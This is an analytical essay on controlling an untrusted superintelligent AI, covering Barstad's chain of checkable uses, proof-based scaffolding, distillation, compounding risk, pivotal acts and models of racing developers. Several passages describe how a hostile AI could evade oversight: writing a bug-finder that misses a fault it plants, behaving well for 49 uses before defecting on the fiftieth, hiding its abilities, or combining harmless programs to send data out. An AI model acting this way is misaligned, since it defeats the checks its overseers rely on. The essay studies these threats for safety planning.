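This history supports Gwern's economic argument better than his argument about intelligence. Language models acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, much as a tool AI would. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, partly supports the argument about intelligence. It learned by trial and error to reason at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics. But the first version couldn't browse the web, so this training improved its answers without enabling it to do more in the world.

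Companies also kept some human involvement. Operator, for example, asked users to confirm before it placed an order. These companies thought their products were safe enough to sell, while a developer who feared that its AI might kill everyone would have a much stronger reason to accept slow human review.

### Barstad's sequence of uses

In *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, Barstad says that people will at some point want or need to use a superintelligent AI in riskier ways. He proposes that they begin with requests whose answers they can check, then use the checked answers as tools for checking more. He suggests that even a team with only days or weeks to spare might have good reason to go step by step, with little time between the steps.

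This could work because the risk of a use depends partly on how well people can check the result. Letting an untrusted AI rewrite a bank's software would be reckless if nobody could tell what it had changed, but much less so if the bank had a reliable tool that listed every change in the program's behaviour.

A chain could start with the proved code rewrites described earlier, using a simple proof checker that people wrote themselves.

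Barstad would then use these rewrites as building blocks in other proofs, including proofs of exactly how two programs differ. Suppose the bank has an old and a new program for calculating interest, each 5,000 lines long. A series of proved rewrites might turn the old program into one that differs from the new one on only one line. The bank's staff could then focus on whether that line should change, instead of comparing the two programs in full.

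Next, the operators ask for better checking tools. Barstad's second dialogue suggests narrow programs that look for bugs, propose tests or find parts that several programs could share. People can easily confirm some of what these tools report, such as an input that crashes a program.

With these tools, people could take on larger programs. Suppose a team can carefully review 500 lines of code a week and wants a 10,000-line simulator of a chemical plant, which would take 20 weeks to review in full. If 9,500 of those lines come from parts the team has already checked in other programs, reviewing the new code takes one week, though the team must also check that the old parts work together. Barstad would accept a slower or more complicated program if less of its behaviour were hard to verify. He hopes people could eventually test such programs on physical systems whose behaviour is already known,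 then use them to predict how a new machine would behave. Building a machine from the AI's design would still be risky, but people would have a much better idea of what it would do.

The chain is weakest where people start to treat a tool's failure to find faults as evidence that there are none. A hostile AI could write a bug-finder that overlooks a rare kind of error in calculating dates, then put an error of that kind into the simulator. The bug-finder would find nothing wrong, and everyone would feel safer than before. The operators should therefore use AI-written tools to find faults but not to certify that there are none, unless the simple checker has verified a proof that the tool itself is correct.

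Barstad's imaginary friend also points out that tools for messier tasks may have to resemble a general AI, which would make them just as hard to verify. Barstad's own gut feeling is "somewhat optimistic". He may be right, but the chain could still stop at an excellent simulator of a chemical plant.

### Scaffolding and distillation

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro compares a similar plan to building a stone arch. An arch is unstable until it is finished, so builders hold the stones up with a wooden form and remove it at the end. Omohundro would begin with limited AI systems that people can prove safe. These would help to design more powerful systems with fewer limits, and to prove that those are safe too.

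Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), a set of slides from Omohundro's company, adds an intermediate step. The first system would run on ordinary computers and design new hardware that people could prove more about. The second would run on that hardware, with fewer constraints but stronger guarantees. The slides warn that proofs are only as good as their model of the machine. For example, a proof might assume that a program can't change memory it never writes to, but on some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in an adjacent row.

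In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that AI will soon make such proofs practical for powerful systems, and that this is the only path that guarantees a safe and controlled general AI. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests having neural networks learn new methods and then write them out as verified software. He conjectures that a more intelligent network could write out a larger share of what it has learned. That would help Barstad's plan, but a network that can write out its methods may still omit some of them.

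Omohundro's plan starts with a system that someone has proved safe, while Barstad's starts with a superintelligence that nobody trusts. A developer in Barstad's scenario can't start Omohundro's sequence without going back to a weaker AI.

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) describes a plan for developers whose AIs can already improve themselves but are too opaque to understand. The developers ask the AI for the smallest system that can still learn almost anything ("MDL" stands for minimum description length). A smaller system has less room for anything it doesn't need. It wouldn't contain an English dictionary, for example, because a dictionary takes up a lot of space and the system could learn English later. Drexler expects it to lose any detailed plans for the outside world for the same reason.

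The developers then teach separate copies one subject each. A copy that designs aircraft might learn about heat and airflow but nothing about politics. They can also restore each copy to its original state after every task, so that it doesn't build up a picture of the world. Armstrong doubted that withholding information would help much, because a superintelligence can deduce a lot from very little. Drexler would reply that some facts, such as the vocabulary of Chinese, can't be deduced from mathematics alone.

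Drexler combines the specialists into larger systems. In his engineering example, one program talks to the user and turns the request into a technical specification. Others propose designs, test them in simulation and store the best ones in a catalogue. The catalogue lets the system learn from experience even though the individual programs keep no memory of past work.

However, an untrusted AI makes the small system. If it left a plan inside, the developers might not realise that an even smaller system was possible. Drexler suggests instead shrinking an earlier saved version that didn't yet pose a problem. This is sensible if the developers have such a version and can recognise it, but they can't be sure of either if the AI has been hiding its abilities.

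### Fifty small risks

Barstad wants to keep the total risk of all the steps low, which is harder than keeping each step's risk low. If *n* uses are independent and each has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Fifty uses with a 1% risk each give a total risk of about 39%, and fifty with a 0.1% risk each give about 5%. To keep the total to 1%, the operators would have to reduce the risk of each use to about 0.02%.

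A long chain of uses can still be worthwhile if the earlier ones make the last much safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the final use has a 60% risk without preparation and a 5% risk after fifty preparatory uses. The total risk is then about 10% if each preparatory use carries a 0.1% risk, and about 43% if each carries a 1% risk. But if the preparation only reduces the final risk to 40%, fifty uses at 1% each bring the total to about 64%, which is worse than the 60% risk without them.

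Fifty uses of one AI aren't independent, because the same goals lie behind all of them. If the average risk per use is fixed, this shared cause reduces the total risk. Fifty independent uses with a 1% risk each would carry a total risk of 39%. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the AI is misaligned, and that each use carries a 2% risk if it is and none if it isn't. The average risk per use is still 1%, but the total falls to about 32%. If a single hidden flaw would make all fifty uses fail together or not at all, the total is only 1%.

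But a shared cause can also make each use riskier than the operators think. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If they fail independently, one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same faults, one in ten gets past, a hundred times as many as operators who assumed independence would expect. A hostile AI would look for faults that all the checks miss. Drexler asks which safety measures people can treat as independent and which fail for the same reasons, but leaves the question open.

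The AI can also choose when to misbehave. It might be helpful for 49 uses and misbehave on the fiftieth because that one gives it the most power. People could then infer almost nothing about the fiftieth use from its good record. People can learn from an early failure unless, as MIRI stresses, it kills everyone.

The products of separate uses can be dangerous together. A program that compresses files and a program that sends maintenance reports might each be harmless, but together they could secretly send data out of the building. Fifty programs form 1,225 pairs and an even greater number of larger groups. The operators therefore need to check the whole collection as it grows, as well as each new program.

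### Layers and the problem underneath

Barstad's friend worries that all these techniques avoid the "core" of the problem, and adds that complications meant to improve security can weaken it. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, Barstad replies that he isn't sure to what extent the problem has a core.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that nobody has a general way to give an AI particular inner properties or to verify that it has them. Barstad's chain is meant to avoid this problem for the first AI by never relying on its goals. But the chain is supposed to end with an aligned AI, and people do need to know that AI's goals.

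The friend also objects that even a perfect search only finds whatever scores highest, so someone still has to write a scoring rule that reflects what people want. Barstad answers that other narrow programs could help to write the rule, and that an imperfect rule is often useful, such as one that scores code by how easy it is to read. This is convincing for code, because people will notice if the code that scores highest is a mess, but less convincing for the goals of a superintelligence, because people might not notice a mistake until the AI was too powerful to correct.

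Following a single mistake through every layer can show whether the extra layers are hiding a problem. Suppose people leave an important requirement out of a specification. A proof checker can't detect the omission. Three other programs written from the same specification may behave the same way, in which case comparing them reveals nothing. A tool that writes tests from the specification won't test for the missing requirement either. Despite these checks, the operators' only real protection against this mistake is a person who reads the specification and notices what is missing.

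## Why less careful developers change which use is best

A developer that builds up its checking tools one proof at a time may need months or years, and its competitors may not wait. They may also be less careful, as the imaginary friend in Barstad's *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* points out, and this can change which use of the AI is best.

### The argument from other developers

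Suppose a company keeps a superintelligent AI on isolated machines and asks it only to confirm multiplications. The AI does no harm, but the company's caution doesn't stop a competitor from connecting an equally powerful and equally untrustworthy AI to the internet two years later, and that AI kills everyone.

The argument has three premises: restricting one AI doesn't restrict any other, other developers will eventually reach the same capability, and at least one of them will be less careful. If all three are true, a use that achieves nothing doesn't reduce the danger from other developers.

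Restricting one company's AI does not directly restrict another's, but companies and governments respond to each other's behaviour. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other side does. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that one side's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, restraint could reduce the danger from others even if the restrained AI never produces anything useful.

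In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky defends the premise about capability. He says that the chips used for AI are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. An agreement among the most powerful developers would only delay this unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. A delay could still be valuable if Christiano is right that AI will help with alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, because later developers might then have safety methods that the first one lacked.

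Some experimental evidence suggests that competition makes people less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind in two-player races. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe kind. But players in a game don't expect to die if it goes badly, and almost nobody running an AI company wants a catastrophe, so careless developers might become careful once they understood the danger.

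*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this objection mathematically. Two firms advance their AI while safety research improves at a steady rate, and both risk ruin if capabilities get too far ahead of safety. If the danger is high enough, neither firm gains by abandoning mutual restraint alone, so restraint is an equilibrium, while mutual racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, so the firms could end up in either. The result helps only if the firms recognise the danger. Christiano doubts there will be a strong consensus about it before AI systems pose a meaningful annual risk of extinction.

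None of these objections refutes the argument, but they affect how large the danger from other developers is, and the best way to use the AI depends heavily on that.

### A model of total risk

Let *a* be the chance that a developer's own use of its AI causes a catastrophe. Let *r* be the chance that other developers would cause one if nobody stopped them, and *b* the chance that the developer's use prevents it. The total risk is then

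$$a+(1-a)(1-b)r$$

The first term is the chance that the developer causes a catastrophe. The second is the chance that it doesn't, but fails to prevent one caused by somebody else.

The table compares three uses from the ladder, and all its inputs are invented. Checked proofs and code might reduce the danger from other developers, for example by removing software flaws that a rival's AI could use to spread.

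| Use | *a* | *b* | Total risk if *r* = 0.5 | Total risk if *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication questions only | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Checked proofs and code | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.363 | 0.054 |
| Internet access | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.604 |

If other developers have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, checked proofs and code are the best of the three uses. The developer takes on a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe itself, but reduces the total risk from 50% to about 36%. If other developers are fairly safe, the same 2% risk outweighs the benefit, and multiplication questions are slightly better.

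The order of these two uses changes when

$$r=\frac{a}{1-(1-a)(1-b)}=\frac{0.02}{0.314}\approx 0.064$$

The developer should choose checked proofs and code if the rival risk, *r*, is above about 6.4%. Internet access is the best choice only if *r* is above about 96%. On these numbers, a very dangerous use makes sense only to someone who is nearly certain of disaster without it.

Many developers who each seem fairly safe can together produce a high *r*. If five developers each have an independent 13% chance of causing a catastrophe, each could truthfully say that it probably won't cause one, but the chance that at least one of them will is about 50%.

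The model treats *a*, *b* and *r* as independent, although they can affect each other. If a developer's dangerous use frightens its rivals into hurrying, *r* rises. Anyone who steals the AI may use it in ways its developer never would. A use that takes too long may have a low *b* because the rivals finish first. These effects could easily matter more than the differences in the table.

### Pivotal acts

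Yudkowsky thinks *r* is close to 1 unless somebody does something drastic. In *AGI Ruin*, he says the first developers must carry out a *pivotal act*, a single very large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. He says he doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a real pivotal act would take.

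Because of this view, he would accept an AI that completed a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This follows from the model if *r* is 1, because a use that has a 50% chance of catastrophe and otherwise stops all rivals gives a total risk of 50%, compared with 100% for doing nothing.

He also claims that no weak, safe system could perform a pivotal act. People would need to find a task that it could do safely, that would stop every other developer, and that they couldn't already do without AI. He sees no reason why any task should meet all three conditions. People can't stop their rivals today because those rivals have similar abilities and don't want to stop. He concludes that stopping them would take an AI that can do things people couldn't work out for themselves, and he thinks a system that powerful is dangerous unless its developers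 have aligned it.

This is a good argument against relying on a weak AI, but it applies less directly to a restricted use of a strong one. A superintelligence that may output only a checked proof is very capable, even though the restriction leaves it little influence. Whether people could do anything pivotal with such proofs is a separate question. Bob asked Alice the same thing about her box on the Moon, and nobody in that dialogue found an answer.

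Christiano's main reply is that no single act has to be pivotal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he lists several ways aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. For example, an unaligned AI would find it harder to spread if other systems had already repaired most of the world's insecure computers.

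Small contributions can add up. Suppose ten separate projects each remove 10% of the remaining risk from rivals, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they remove about 65% of the risk from rivals. If *r* starts at 50%, total risk falls to about 18%, half the table's figure for checked proofs and code. But the projects may achieve nothing if they all rely on persuading the same government to act and it refuses.

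Christiano is talking about aligned systems, whose help people could trust. A developer who doesn't know an AI's goals could use it only for the items on his list whose results people can check, such as software repairs that come with proofs or demonstrations of dangers that people can reproduce.

Others agree that something large is needed but object to the idea of a single act. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* instead uses the term "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, because nobody yet knows what form a realistic defence would take. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch suggests that many people and institutions could bring about the change together. He admits that this takes more coordination but thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risks.

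*Pivotal acts means something specific* defends the original idea of a pivotal act against the objection that single heroic acts rarely decide anything in real life. It argues that rules of thumb drawn from ordinary events fail without warning in exceptional cases, and that superintelligent AI would be new enough to be such a case. That is fair, but it shows only that a pivotal act is possible, and gives a developer no reason to think its own plan is the exception.

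### A licence for haste

The argument from rivals is easy to abuse. A developer who wants to give its AI more freedom can always say that a less careful developer will do so first.

An honest mistake can lead a developer to choose the most dangerous use. Suppose internet access has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the developer believes it is 10%. With the other numbers unchanged and *r* at 50%, the developer calculates a total risk of 19% and concludes that internet access is by far the best of the three uses. The true total is 64%, which makes it the worst. Developers who are proud of their own work and suspicious of their rivals' are likely to make this mistake, because they tend to underestimate *a* and overestimate *r*.

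The problem gets worse when several developers reason this way. If five developers each accept an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe in order to stop the others from causing one, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 41%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares a race between major powers to global Russian roulette, and warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind.

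Critch makes a different case against developers who plan to shut down their rivals by force. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers hacking, tiny robots that destroy chips, mass media campaigns and threats. He argues that intending to do such things causes harm long before anyone can do them. Other companies learn of the plan, perhaps from former employees, and fear for their property and safety, so they race harder and take more risks. Trust also breaks down inside the company with the plan, and if it ever gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop them.

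In the model's terms, planning to raise *b* by force also raises *a* and *r*. Critch adds that an AI told to attack other companies' hardware might be deceptive. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to use them.

The formula also counts only catastrophes, so a company that used its AI to take over the world without killing anyone would appear to have done very well. Christiano points out that a developer with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order. Governments would see such a developer as a threat to their existence, and he expects a much more forceful response from them than Yudkowsky does.

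Critch would rather have developers show their systems' abilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and who could then help to regulate it. One reader of his essay replied that people contemplate pivotal acts precisely because most organisations aren't worried. The reader argued that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that telling such people this is a job for the United Nations is no use if they can't persuade the United Nations to care.

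A better actor may fail to act, but pessimism about governments doesn't make a private plan any safer. Someone who gives regulation a 10% chance of success still has to show that force would do better once its own risks are included. Christiano says that restricting dangerous AI by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still gives it better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival overall.

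### How rivalry affects care

The analysis so far has taken each developer's carefulness as given. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model in which competition determines how careful developers are.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random from 0 to *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

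A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't mind which team succeeds if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all teams start at the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

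$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If *μ*/(*en*) is above 1, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, that chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where all the teams know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

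| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two ignorant teams eliminates the danger, because neither then cares enough about winning to give up any safety. Merging teams also helps in all these cases. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, agreeing on common aims and combining projects, which can all be done without asking an AI anything.

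"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can see how close its nearest rival is, and it takes more risks if the gap is small. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak.

Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust and make agreements harder to reach, so developers shouldn't necessarily keep everything secret. In a race without an agreement, publishing information about capabilities may make everyone more reckless, but an agreement to slow down may be impossible to enforce without that information.

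The model assumes that safety always reduces speed and that the first AI determines the outcome. A restriction that reduces speed only slightly, such as accepting only a checked delivery route, would cause less of a problem than the model suggests. The second assumption rules out the case Barstad's friend fears, in which a careless developer follows a careful winner. The model is most useful for explaining why the leading developer may itself become less careful.

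### Slowing every developer at once

An agreement can do more than a better use of one AI because it reduces *r* directly. If it lowered *r* from 50% to 20% in the earlier example, a developer that asked only multiplication questions would face a total risk of 20%, compared with 36% for a developer that used checked proofs and code without an agreement. Combining the agreement with checked proofs and code would lower the risk to about 16%.

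In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much such an agreement might achieve. Gan imagines three companies approaching an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making their AI more capable. If they race, they reach the goal in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule holds all three to the pace that best serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

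The companies race because hurrying improves a company's chance of winning the market, and each considers only its own losses even though its speed endangers all three. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Under a common rule, no company gets a head start, so this reason to hurry disappears.

A company that slows down alone achieves much less. Its rivals may slow down a little, keep the same speed or speed up, depending on how valuable the market is compared with what each company would have anyway. With Gan's baseline numbers, if one company slows down slightly, the others don't change their speed. This supports the premise that restricting oneself doesn't restrict others, although if a company slows down more, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

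These figures come from a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the chosen speed. The 6% also requires them to use just 0.06% of their computing power to make AI more capable, which is close to stopping. If the rule is allowed to delay the goal by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk would be too high to call the rule a solution.

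### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

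This company policy follows the argument from rivals. It is reasonable for a single company that takes its competitors' behaviour as fixed, because pausing would give the lead to someone who might be less careful. But suppose three companies with this policy are within a month of each other. None has a significant lead, so none would pause, even if all three thought the danger was too high. If each promised to pause whenever the others did, they would avoid this problem.

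Companies still paused some work on their own that summer. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies were responding to the behaviour of their own systems, so the pauses were attempts to reduce *a*. They show that competition doesn't rule out all restraint, but a few weeks is a far smaller sacrifice than the years in Gan's model.

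In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to ANI's 2026 report on the essay's reception, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The essay doesn't simply reverse the February policy. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but they reduce its lead only a little, whereas slowing down alone could reduce it a great deal.

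On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. So each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

Audits could still reduce the danger if they made companies devote more computing power to safety research. In Gan's model, a rule that raises every company's share from 5% to 25% reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The companies respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit: they raise the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable from 50% to 75%. With safety research still at 25% and a common limit on speed, the chance is about 4%.
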